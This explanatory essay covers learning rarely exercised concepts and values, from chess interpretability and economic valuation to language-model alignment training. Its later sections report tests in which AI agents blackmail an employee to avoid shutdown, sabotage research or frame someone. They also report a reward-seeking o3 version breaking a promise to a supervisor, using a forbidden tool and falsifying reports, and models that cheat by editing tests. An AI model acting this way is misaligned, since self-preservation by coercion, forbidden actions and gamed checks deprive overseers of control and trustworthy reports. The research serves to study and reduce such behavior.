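A model can also encode something that its training data never showed directly. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes Adam Karvonen's 2024 finding that a language model trained only on lists of chess moves represented the board and used this representation in its computations. The location of the pieces affects nearly every move, so tracking them improves a model's predictions far more than learning a rare concept would. The 2026 paper also found that a higher skill setting made the network use deeper layers even though its parameters stayed the same, so what a network uses can depend on its instructions.

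In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found a more surprising gap between computation and behavior in Leela Chess Zero, the engine called Leela in the commentary studies. Leela learned in the same way as AlphaZero. They sent the activations from each of its 15 layers directly to the output that chooses moves, skipping the remaining layers. This technique, the *logit lens*, shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. In many chess puzzles, an intermediate layer already favored the winning move, but the full network chose another. They collected 8,648 of these puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles".

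The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87 percent of these puzzles and ended in checkmate in 46 percent. The network usually chose a quiet move instead. But in 97 percent of the puzzles, its separate value output was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the chosen move.

An intermediate layer might sometimes pick the right move by luck. To test for this, Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the network had looked ahead. Jenner and colleagues showed in 2024 that Leela represents the player's move two turns ahead while choosing the current move, and that changing this representation affects the choice. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) used the same methods on a version of Leela that receives only the current board. The normal version also receives earlier positions, which makes it harder to create altered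 boards for patching.

Sandmann and colleagues found the same signs of look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles. Probes identified the later move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles the network solved. Probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so the lower score may not reflect weaker look-ahead. Patching and removing connections showed that information about the later move still raised the probability of the winning move. The network had therefore encoded the solution and partly used it, but something else outweighed it.

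Sandmann and colleagues attribute these failures to a preference for safe play that grows stronger in the later layers. They tested this by *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations. When they steered the network to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. With the same settings, it solved 519 more puzzles from a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had solved before. Adding random directions helped much less. This is good evidence that the preference contributes to the failures, though they did not work out how the network implements it.

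When Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move an average of 93.1 percent of its visits, so the training objective did not favor the wrong moves. Training on these positions would have taught the network to play the winning move, but they had most likely never come up. A preference that works well in ordinary games carried over to positions where it was wrong. This suggests that when a concept seems to be missing, the learner may be able to work out the right action in a new situation but still follow the habit that suited the old ones. Neither a move record nor a probe would reveal this.

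### Finding rare concepts

Most positions in ordinary games help little in studying a rare concept. If a concept applies to one position in 10,000, a collection of five million positions contains about 500 examples. The smallest training set that McGrath and colleagues used for a yes-or-no concept had 50,363 positions, half of them with the concept. Probing an unbalanced random sample would be worse, because a probe that always predicted "absent" would be right 99.99 percent of the time.

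Balancing the 500 examples with 500 others would solve that problem but leave too little data to train a probe with 16,384 weights. A linear probe that large can usually fit any labels on 1,000 positions, even random ones. Testing on held-out positions would reveal pure memorization, but a low score might mean only that the probe had too little data. If the condition never arises in the games, there are no examples to balance.

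Researchers therefore need to build positions that contain the concept, as Lovering and colleagues did for Hex and Du did for ladders. If the concept is confounded with another feature, they also need positions that separate the two, like the earlier boards with stones at K10, D16, M12 and M15. Otherwise a probe could score perfectly by detecting only the other feature.

Researchers can't always change one concept without changing another. In an example from McGrath and colleagues, a queen stands between its own king and an enemy piece. Moving the queen out of danger would expose the king to check, so removing "the queen can be captured" also changes "the king is in check". Researchers could change the network's activations instead of the board, but the network may then behave in ways it never would in a real position.

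*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tests whether probes still work in unfamiliar positions. The model is a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, so familiar opening patterns are less useful, but ideas such as controlling the center still apply. Expert players labeled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts.

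Lomasov and colleagues trained probes on ordinary chess positions and tested them on both kinds of position. With their most accurate type of probe, the score fell from 83.6 to 72.4 percent for knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight), from 85.7 to 74.6 percent for pawn play in the center, and only from 77.2 to 72.9 percent for control of the center.

They interpret the drop as evidence that the network memorized patterns instead of learning the concepts. They may be right, and the network does play Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess. But the probes had also trained only on ordinary positions, so they may have relied on features that accompany a concept there, even if the network encodes the concept itself in both games. Training probes on Chess960 positions could help settle this. Lomasov and colleagues tried it, but they had only 240 positions, and the results were generally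 no better. Many more labeled positions would be needed to tell whether the network encodes a concept weakly or the probe is poor at detecting it.

Methods that start from the network instead of a list of human concepts still need suitable positions. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) breaks a chess network's activations into many features, then interprets each one from the squares where it is most active. Rules about the position provide a statistical check, and three chess players scored how consistent and complex the features were. The analysis uses up to 1,000 activations of each feature from a random set of positions. A feature that responds only to a very rare pattern might never be active in such a set, which would leave its meaning unknown.

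Researchers can use constructed positions to show that a network encodes a concept, but if the concept never mattered in training, this is weak evidence that the network will use it. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one of the same design would help show whether training made the concept easier to read from the activations. To test whether the network uses the concept in the ladder from D4, a researcher would then have to compare its moves with and without a white stone at K10, and check whether patching activations between the two boards reverses its choice.

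## Values that people seldom act on

A *seldom-exercised value* is something a person or system cares about that rarely or never affects its observed actions. For example, a neighbor may care a great deal about rescuing a stranger from a burning house but never face that choice. Such a value is harder to test than a Go network's concepts, which researchers can test by moving a stone, because nobody can start a fire to learn whether the neighbor would go back inside.

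Such values can be missing from a record of behavior in the same ways as concepts in games. Poisoning is an avoided outcome for a pharmacist who checks every dose, so the record contains the checks but not the harm they prevent. Other values are missing because of unmet conditions. The treasurer of a small club may never have had a chance to take money unnoticed, and a neighbor may never have seen a house on fire. Honesty can also be a confounded concept. A mechanic in a small town never charges for an unnecessary repair, but the customers all know one another, so cheating would also be bad for business, and honesty and self-interest predict the same invoices. The two would predict different invoices only for a customer who is passing through and will never return.

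### Why behavior alone is not enough

The argument that behavior cannot reveal such values has five steps:

1. A record of behavior is evidence for a value only if the person would probably have acted differently without it.
2. For some values, the record contains no situation in which the person would have acted differently.
3. People with and without such a value would therefore have produced the same record, so the record cannot tell them apart.
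4. The value can still determine what the person would want in a situation outside the record.
5. An observer who has to act for the person in that situation therefore needs some information besides the record.

Bayes' rule expresses the third step exactly. If $\tau$ is the record and $H$ means that the person holds the value, then

$$\frac{P(H \mid \tau)}{P(\text{not } H \mid \tau)} = \frac{P(\tau \mid H)}{P(\tau \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}.$$

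When the second step holds, the first fraction on the right is 1. An observer who starts by believing that two in three mechanics are honest on principle will hold exactly the same belief after reading 10,000 invoices.

The second step is the easiest to dispute. Many seemingly idle values leave small traces in behavior. People buy smoke alarms, write wills and vote, and a treasurer who worries about temptation might ask for a second signature on every check. A varied enough record may therefore leave fewer values undetermined than one would expect. The argument also applies only partly to avoided outcomes. The pharmacist's checks show that an overdose is bad but not how bad, just as the behavior of the expert who never caused a spill was consistent with a wide range of values for a spill.

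The conclusion also doesn't rule out learning these values, but the observer must get the information from another source, such as knowledge of what else the person cares about.

### Inferring values from other values

A machine could match everything a person has revealed about their values and still be wrong about any outcome they have never faced. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. De Font-Reaulx would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, for example, but has never had occasion to show it, such as by running away from one.

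Statistics can help with some of these outcomes. Spotify can recommend a band that a listener has never heard because many people with similar taste have heard it. This works less well for situations peculiar to one person's life, and not at all for events without precedent, such as a new kind of catastrophe. The problem also grows with what a machine can do. Information about music is enough for a program that only picks the next song, but a program with much wider effects also needs information about what people think of those effects.

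De Font-Reaulx argues that the problem is still solvable, because people solve it all the time. Anyone can predict that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, without having met the cousin. The prediction follows from other things the cousin almost certainly values, such as health. The proposal is to give machines the same ability. If a person's world model (their beliefs about what causes what) connects an outcome $o$ to other outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then the value of $o$ is

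$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i),$$

where $r(o)$ is how much the person values $o$ for its own sake. The impact on an outcome $x$ is the difference that $o$ makes to its expected value:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Impact}(o,x) = {} & \big[V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)\big] \\ & - \big[V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o)\big].\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\neg$ means "not", and the probabilities are the person's own beliefs. Suppose the cousin values a sting at −100 and no sting at 0. If the cousin believes there is a 10 percent chance of a sting with a scorpion in the room and no chance without one, the scorpion has a value of −10. An observer could learn how bad stings are to the cousin by watching the cousin around wasps.

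An observer can also infer values from actions. When Miriam gets a flu shot, an observer can infer that she wants to be vaccinated, and then that she wants to avoid the flu. According to de Font-Reaulx, standard inverse reinforcement learning tends to omit the second step. It assigns a number to being vaccinated but can't represent that Miriam wants the vaccine because she wants to stay healthy. A machine with only that number might arrange a second, useless shot, or fail to tell her about a better way to avoid the flu.

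This proposal is theoretical, with no experiment, and it works best for outcomes that matter because of their effects. The term $r(o)$ has to come from somewhere else. Cheating a regular customer loses the mechanic business, so it has a negative value whether or not the mechanic cares about honesty. Cheating a stranger who is passing through has no such effect, so only $r(o)$ is left, and the invoices did not reveal it. The formula can easily predict that people would hate a new kind of catastrophe, but predicting how much risk of one they would accept also requires magnitudes that the observer may not have.

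Finally, people can value something because of a false belief. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who values smoking only because they think it is harmless, and leaves open whether a machine should help them get what they want or what they would want if they knew smoking was harmful.

### When the observer misjudges what the actor understood

An observer who is wrong about a person's beliefs can also be wrong about their values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that can only be reached through an unlocked building. If Alice doesn't realize the building is unlocked, she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knew will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

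Rane and colleagues turned this into an experiment on grids with a pink goal, a yellow goal and several dark blue three-by-three blocks of squares. Some blocks contained light blue squares, called notches, that a walker could pass through. The four types of simulated walker differed in which goal they preferred and whether they understood notches. Each type crossed three grids.

The hardest type of walker to interpret preferred pink but treated every block as solid. In one grid, this walker could still reach the pink goal and went there. In the other two, it went to yellow because the blocks seemed to close off the pink goal. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program, built on the assumption that every walker understood notches, inferred with high confidence that this one preferred yellow.

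A second program inferred the preference and the walker's understanding together. It calculated

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\, P(R, \tilde{T}),$$

where $\zeta$ stands for the observed routes, $R$ for the rewards of the two goals, and $\tilde{T}$ for the walker's own idea of where it is possible to go. A walker who preferred yellow would have gone there in all three grids. One who preferred pink and understood notches would have reached pink in all three. Only a preference for pink combined with ignorance of notches fits the routes, and the program found it.

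It could do so only because the record included the grid where the pink goal was open. If the record had contained only the other two grids, a walker who preferred yellow and one who preferred pink but saw no way to reach it could have taken the same routes. The second program would then have had to rely on its initial assumptions, though it could still have represented both possibilities.

Rane and colleagues then showed the routes to 100 people. Between 98 and 99 percent correctly identified the preferred goal for the three easier types of walker, and 70 percent did for the hard type. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the second program's and at 0.76 with the standard program's. The published significance levels match a calculation from only four data points, one for each type of walker, so the difference between these correlations means little by itself. The 70 percent result is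 better evidence, because the standard program got the hard type wrong.

The task was also easier than it would be in life. Participants read in the instructions that notches were hard to see and that a walker would always choose the preferred goal if it seemed reachable. People can evidently allow for a missing concept when they know which one might be missing. In a 2023 preprint with the same title, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for the program, since they knew in advance which feature a walker might overlook. They also give real-world examples of the error. People who don't know they qualify for government aid don't apply for it, and an observer could mistake this for a lack of interest. An observer could also wrongly conclude that a driver who begins to change lanes without seeing the car in the blind spot wants to hit it.

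The same difficulty arises when people judge a machine's behavior instead of acting themselves. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes approved because they thought the hand had grasped a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. A program given the evaluators' beliefs could have treated their approval as approval of grasping.

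In Lang and Forré's model, an evaluator scores a behavior by adding up its features, each multiplied by how much the evaluator likes it. If every business the evaluator sees is exactly as honest as it is profitable, a score of 10 for one unit of each could mean that honesty is worth 10 and profit nothing, that profit is worth 10 and honesty nothing, or that each is worth 5. A single scored example of honesty without profit would show which is right. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the examples cover the combinations of features that can occur. Since the examples can be simulations, an evaluator can judge cases that would never appear in a record of behavior.

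### Simplicity and human writing

A more optimistic view is that learners don't need much of this help. Infinitely many rules fit any set of observations, yet science and everyday learning succeed because people prefer simple rules to complicated ones. Neural networks also tend toward simple functions. "Be honest" is simpler than "be honest except to strangers in green hats", so a network should learn the simpler rule. Language models also learn from the large amount that people write about right and wrong.

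The first half of this argument works against exotic alternatives but not against plausible ones. The profit motive alone can explain the mechanic's honest invoices, prices and opening hours. Adding a separate love of honesty makes the explanation longer without making it fit any better, so a learner that prefers simple explanations will leave it out, unless the value follows from others the learner already needs, as the dislike of scorpions follows from the dislike of stings.

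A novel about a clerk who finds a wallet, an advice column or a court judgment is hard to predict without some idea of what people care about. A value that never affects one person's recorded actions may affect thousands of pages of writing, in which case representing it helps a model predict them. This is a good reason to expect that a model trained on enough text will represent most common values, including many that people seldom act on.

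A model that can predict what people write about a value may not act on that value. LoGos, the Go-playing language model, often favored a bad move even after correctly identifying it as an atari. Writing about values in general also doesn't reveal whether a particular mechanic is honest on principle. Such writing is useful only to the extent that people describe their values accurately, which economists have studied for decades with real money at stake.

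### What a wilderness is worth to people who never visit

Economists usually infer what something is worth to people from what they pay for it or give up to get it. If an oil spill kills fish and keeps tourists away, they can multiply the lost catch by its price and count the empty hotel rooms. But some people who will never see a particular coast or canyon would still be sorry to lose it. The value it has for them is called *non-use value*, or passive-use value.

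The economist and outdoorsman John Krutilla argued for counting such values in his 1967 article "Conservation Reconsidered". According to the economist Banzhaf's history of the idea, Krutilla argued that developing a landscape causes a loss even if it costs nobody money, because the undeveloped landscape is gone. Its continued existence was "a significant part of the real income of many individuals", and they felt its loss. Economists came to call this *existence value*.

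Krutilla gave two reasons to give preservation extra weight. One is that a society can always build a dam later, but it cannot get back a canyon it has flooded, so keeping the choice open is worth something even to people who don't yet care about the canyon. The other is that technology keeps producing substitutes for timber, ore and hydroelectric power, but not for a unique landscape, so the benefits of preservation grow relative to those of development.

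Krutilla and two colleagues applied this reasoning to a proposed dam in Hells Canyon on the Snake River. They calculated that preservation would be the better choice if it was worth at least $52,000 to $147,000 in the first year, depending on their assumptions. Estimates of the canyon's value for recreation alone were well above that, so they could reach a conclusion without measuring existence value. This method is useful, but it doesn't help where hardly anyone visits.

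### Asking people what they would pay

The question became urgent in the United States after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. That year, a court upheld the inclusion of passive-use losses in claims for environmental damage, provided that someone could measure them reliably. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel of experts whether this was possible. In the *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) found "neither obvious nor even subtle behavioral trails" to follow.

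The alternative is a survey method called *contingent valuation*. Interviewers describe a program, such as a measure to prevent oil spills, and ask people what they would pay for it or whether they would vote for it at a given cost. Economists call the answers *stated preferences*, as opposed to the preferences people reveal through their choices.

Exxon hired researchers to test the method. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked shoppers at two malls in suburban Atlanta about a plan to keep migrating birds from dying in waste-oil ponds in the southwestern states by covering the ponds. They chose Atlanta because it was far from the ponds, so that most of the value would be non-use value. Three versions of the questionnaire differed only in how many birds the covers would save each year.

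| Birds saved per year | Average amount people would pay | Median | Answers analyzed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 281 |

These averages come to 4 cents per bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the last. The answers varied so widely that the study could have missed a modest increase. The difference between the first and last groups is $8, with a standard error of about $15 based on the published spread, so a true increase of $30 is possible. But if the amount had grown anywhere near as fast as the number of birds, the increase would have been obvious.

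The questionnaires worked like contrast pairs in which the number of birds changed, and the answers hardly depended on that number. People may have been paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, which economists call a "warm glow". Arrow and colleagues mention a more charitable explanation. The questionnaire described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", so respondents may have thought of both as a small share. Even so, the panel thought the result raised serious questions.

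The form of the question affected people's answers more than the number of birds did. In a second experiment, on oil spills, Desvousges and colleagues asked some people how much they would pay and others whether they would pay a given amount. Only 3 percent of the first group named $1,000 or more, but 34 percent of those asked about $1,000 said they would pay it.

People also tend to promise more than they pay, which is called *hypothetical bias*. Arrow and colleagues describe a Norwegian study in which people said they would pay significantly more to join an environmental organization than they did when given the chance. In another study, researchers asked one group whether it would donate to maintain the flow of two Montana rivers where rare fish spawned, and invited a similar group to donate on the spot. More people were willing to give when the donation was hypothetical, but the actual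 donors gave about as much as the hypothetical donors had promised. One analysis found that surveys overestimated even the quantity of strawberries people would buy, sometimes by 50 percent.

In these studies, people mostly exaggerated a preference that at least some of them had, rather than inventing one. Arrow and colleagues concluded that careful surveys are informative enough that they could be the starting point for deciding damages in court. Their guidelines call for personal interviews, a question in the form of a vote, reminders of what else the money could buy, and a follow-up question about the reasons for each answer. Under these guidelines, a survey is unreliable if its results don't vary enough with the size of the damage.

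They also reported that market research surveys estimate relative demand better than absolute demand, so they proposed asking people whether a spill is worse than a standard example instead of asking for a dollar figure. This suggests that testimony can help an observer discover that a value exists and roughly where it ranks, but is much less reliable for estimating how much of something else people would give up for it.

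### Where the comparison with games fails

Commentators on chess and Go make mistakes too, but others can check what they write. If a reviewer claims that White can't run because of a ladder, anyone can play out the moves. An engine can examine thousands of continuations, and the rules determine who has won. That is why KataGo could learn about rings from the results of its own games.

Testimony about values has no final result to check it against. Arrow and colleagues acknowledge that researchers usually cannot validate stated passive-use values against outside evidence. They propose partial checks, such as testing whether similar surveys predict the outcome of real referendums. A survey could pass that test and still be wrong about a loss that nobody votes on.

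Even an actual choice may not show whether someone holds a value. Suppose a club's treasurer has always said that stealing from the club would be unthinkable, then takes some money while deeply in debt. Perhaps the treasurer never valued honesty as much as they claimed, or perhaps they valued it and failed to live up to it, as their shame afterward might suggest. By contrast, a Go player who insists that a ladder works is wrong if White escapes.

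New situations can also force people to decide what a value applies to. Before hospitals had ventilators, a person whose brain had permanently stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then their heart stopped too, so nobody had to decide which of these counted as death. Ventilators made that decision necessary because they can keep the heart beating after the brain has permanently stopped working. People's answers depended partly on what they thought mattered about being alive. Earlier records of how people treated the dead did not contain the answer, and many people would not have had one if asked. By contrast, the rules of Go determine which stones are captured even on boards nobody has seen.

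Finally, people disagree about values. In an article on public land, Krutilla (1967) warned against letting the majority decide each case separately. If most people want lakes for swimming and water skiing, and a few want to canoe in white water, these decisions could eventually turn every wild river into a lake. Krutilla wanted to provide for each group according to its size and the strength of its preference. But the bird survey measured strength of preference poorly, and weighing one group's preference against another's is itself a judgment about values. Two Go players who disagree about a ladder can settle the question by playing it out, but building a dam might not settle the disagreement between canoeists and water skiers.

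## Teaching language models values without demonstrations

Developers want language models to act well even in situations that training rarely or never includes. In 2025, Anthropic reported tests in which models from several developers faced invented ethical dilemmas. In one, an AI agent that handles a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the employee in charge is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he canceled the shutdown.

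Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the behavior mainly to training that didn't cover situations like the tests. Nearly all the training meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless consisted of conversations with a user, whereas in the tests the model could act on its own, for instance by sending emails. The researchers think the model fell back on expectations learned from earlier training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI systems. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 was much less likely to sabotage cancer research when the prompt called the AI "Claude" than when it used another name. This fits their explanation, since the effect of the safety training seems to have depended partly on the name.

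### Documents that describe a value

Language models learn from text, so a developer can train them on text that describes a value instead of demonstrating it. A made-up news article might report that Claude has never threatened anyone to keep itself running. The loss is the same as in behavioral cloning, but the model predicts a journalist's sentences instead of an assistant's replies. The article changes the model's behavior only if the model applies what it learned about Claude when it acts as Claude. Researchers call this kind of learning *out of context* because the information comes from training, not from the prompt.

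*Synthetic document finetuning* trains a model on documents written by a language model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Researchers first write a description of a world in which some claim is true. A language model then extracts facts from the description and expands them into thousands of varied documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The researchers train the target model on these documents. According to Højmark and colleagues, earlier work found that models apply claims taught this way to indirectly related tasks and maintain them under hostile questioning. In 2025, Marks and colleagues used the method to teach a model what *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training, supposedly prefer, and the model's behavior changed to match.

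Kutasov and colleagues used synthetic documents to teach Claude's *constitution*, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Some documents discussed Claude and the constitution directly, and others were openly fictional stories about AI characters who act in line with it. The stories did not target blackmail or the other test situations. A model trained on a large set of these documents, and then on ordinary conversations, used blackmail in 19 percent of test runs, compared with 65 percent without the documents.

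The stories could describe a character's reasons and state of mind as well as actions. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar behavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The mixture with stories also contained more text, which may account for part of the gain. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the stories needed any particular content beyond showing a kind and ethical AI.

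They also tested whether the format mattered by turning each set of documents into conversations in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and were less likely to invent things about it than models trained on the conversations. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model has already learned most of its facts from documents, while conversations may teach it only that the assistant tends to make such statements, whether or not they are true.

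### Refusals with and without reasons

Developers can also teach a value that ordinary use seldom exercises by inventing situations that exercise it. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of *honeypots*, scenarios that give the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI system. The scenarios resembled the three used for testing, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

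In the first experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation in situations very similar to those in the three tests. The average rate of misaligned actions in the tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, for instance to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to act openly and to let humans make the final decision. Before training, they removed these instructions but kept the responses. In these responses, the assistant again resisted every temptation, but it was more likely to discuss its values instead of ignoring the unethical option. Training on the best version of these responses reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

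| Training data | Approximate size | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None of these scenarios | – | 22% |
| Refusals | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | 29 million tokens | 3% |
| More refusals with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

(Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.)

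Kutasov and colleagues had turned off the hidden chain of thought for these datasets, so the reasons appeared in the response itself. Training therefore taught the model to write about the ethics of a choice in the same output as the action. As in the explanation studies in simple environments, the added text can show the reason for an action when the action alone does not, such as whether an assistant left a rival alone because it had rejected sabotage as wrong or because it had been too busy to consider it.

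Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset, so the number of examples does not explain the difference. But the added instructions may have changed the assistant's actions as well as its reasons. In one published response, the assistant documents the problem, objects to an unfair rule and looks for a proper channel, which is better behavior than merely leaving a rival system alone. A stricter experiment would delete only the reasoning from the improved transcripts and train a second model on the actions that remain. The 3 percent is also the best result from several sets of instructions, so it may be slightly better than a fresh test would show.

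### Advice about someone else's dilemma

Training a model on honeypots, which are invented scenarios meant to exercise its values, may teach it about those scenarios rather than about the values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on honeypots and had a blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. This evidence is only suggestive because the two models differ in other ways. KataGo's fix for ring attacks also generalized poorly.

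Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user has the dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or getting around oversight, and asks the assistant for advice. The assistant has no tools, and its existence is not at stake. Training on three million tokens of these conversations reduced misaligned actions as much as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots. The resulting model also did better than the honeypot-trained models on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behavior.

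To make the dataset, they divided the constitution into sections and had Claude write a dilemma for each, then improve it. Claude then drafted a response to each dilemma and rewrote it with the relevant section in view. When they skipped improving the dilemmas, the rate of misaligned actions rose from about 1 to 2 percent, which could be due to chance. When they skipped the final rewrite, it rose to 19 percent, almost as high as with no special training. Advice about ethical dilemmas therefore did little unless it closely followed the written principles, and presumably explained them well.

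After training on the advice, which included no dilemmas faced by the model itself, the model reasoned differently when it faced the email dilemma. Before training, a typical response called the affair useful leverage and argued that being decommissioned would prevent the model from pursuing its goal. Afterward, one response considered five options, rejected blackmail as coercion for self-preservation, and accepted the decision to decommission the model because the company's leaders had the authority to make it.

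Developers can also use invented scenarios for reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's own attempts. Researchers at OpenAI found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved results on many other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce this with public models and their own scenarios, using 100 training steps, each with 16 attempts at 32 prompts. They reproduced the effect on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, including in subject areas left out of training and under prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona. The effects were much weaker on other models. They suspect that their scenarios were not good enough for those models, or that the newer ones had less room to improve.

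### Separating two motives

A model may give the right answer because its users want it or because the program that scores its answers rewards it. As long as the program rewards what users want, both motives lead to the same behavior, as with the mechanic's honesty and interest in repeat business. Well-graded answers therefore can't show which motive the model has, no matter how many there are.

Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure this, they changed the model's belief with synthetic documents, because a capable model might disbelieve a description of the grader's preferences in the prompt or recognize it as a test. The documents described only what the grader and other parties wanted. They never showed a model acting on these preferences, because the model being tested might then have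 copied the behavior.

Their first attempts changed only one belief at a time, so the results were ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader rewards a certain style of code and starts using it, it may be aiming for a high score, or it may have inferred that users must like the style too. They saw such inferences in the reasoning of models they had trained to please one particular party. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and switched to that style.

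The solution was to teach each model two opposite preferences. In one copy, the grader prefers a certain feature and the developer prefers the alternative. In the other copy, the preferences are swapped. If the feature appears in a share $p$ of the first copy's outputs and a share $q$ of the second copy's, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader, and a negative value means it sides with the developer. Comparing odds instead of proportions keeps an effect visible even when a feature is already very common or very rare. The two copies work much like a contrast pair, except that they differ in what they have learned rather than in the situation they face.

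Most of the features were matters of programming taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, so following either party did no harm. Each model trained on roughly 20 million tokens of documents, half about each party. The parties were the grader, OpenAI's leadership, users and, as a control, invented EU regulations that a model has little reason to consider while writing code.

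Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified the party that each version favored. On the other three kinds of task, it also worked for the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership, but the version trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly when the grader and users disagreed. The original model had already leaned toward the grader, and this version had learned its new loyalty least well, so the problem may be its training rather than the test.

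They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In one comparison of coding styles, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents mentioned none of the tricks these models had learned.

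### A promise that depended on the grader

The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each of four versions, one for every combination of three features, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, later versions sided more with the grader than earlier ones. When two parties other than the grader disagreed, the results changed comparatively little across versions. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents.

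Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but the task then turned out to require that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

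| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards task completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

For the late version, $\Delta$ is about 4.2, so believing that the grader rewards task completion made the odds of breaking the promise about 68 times as high. For the early version, $\Delta$ is about 0.75, so the belief only about doubled the odds. A second test, in which the model could avoid negative consequences by falsifying reports, showed a similar difference.

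The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewarded task completion. After reading documents that linked honesty to the grader, it broke its promise much less often. In an ordinary test, a model with this second belief would have kept its promise 91 percent of the time, and testers might have concluded that it valued honesty.

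This is good evidence that a motive can go unnoticed in normal behavior and still be measurable, but it comes from a single training run and from tasks much shorter than the ones developers worry about most. A result near zero would also be hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times, and models did not always recall the documents during a task, even when they could answer direct questions about them. A researcher also has to guess the competing motive before testing for it, just as Rane and colleagues had to know in advance which feature of the grid a walker might overlook.

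### Knowing a value without acting on it

In one o3 transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the late version recalled from the documents that the leadership regarded any broken promise as a serious failure. It then reasoned about the tests that the grader would run. Although it could state the developers' preference, it decided to complete the task, made the promise and used the forbidden tool.

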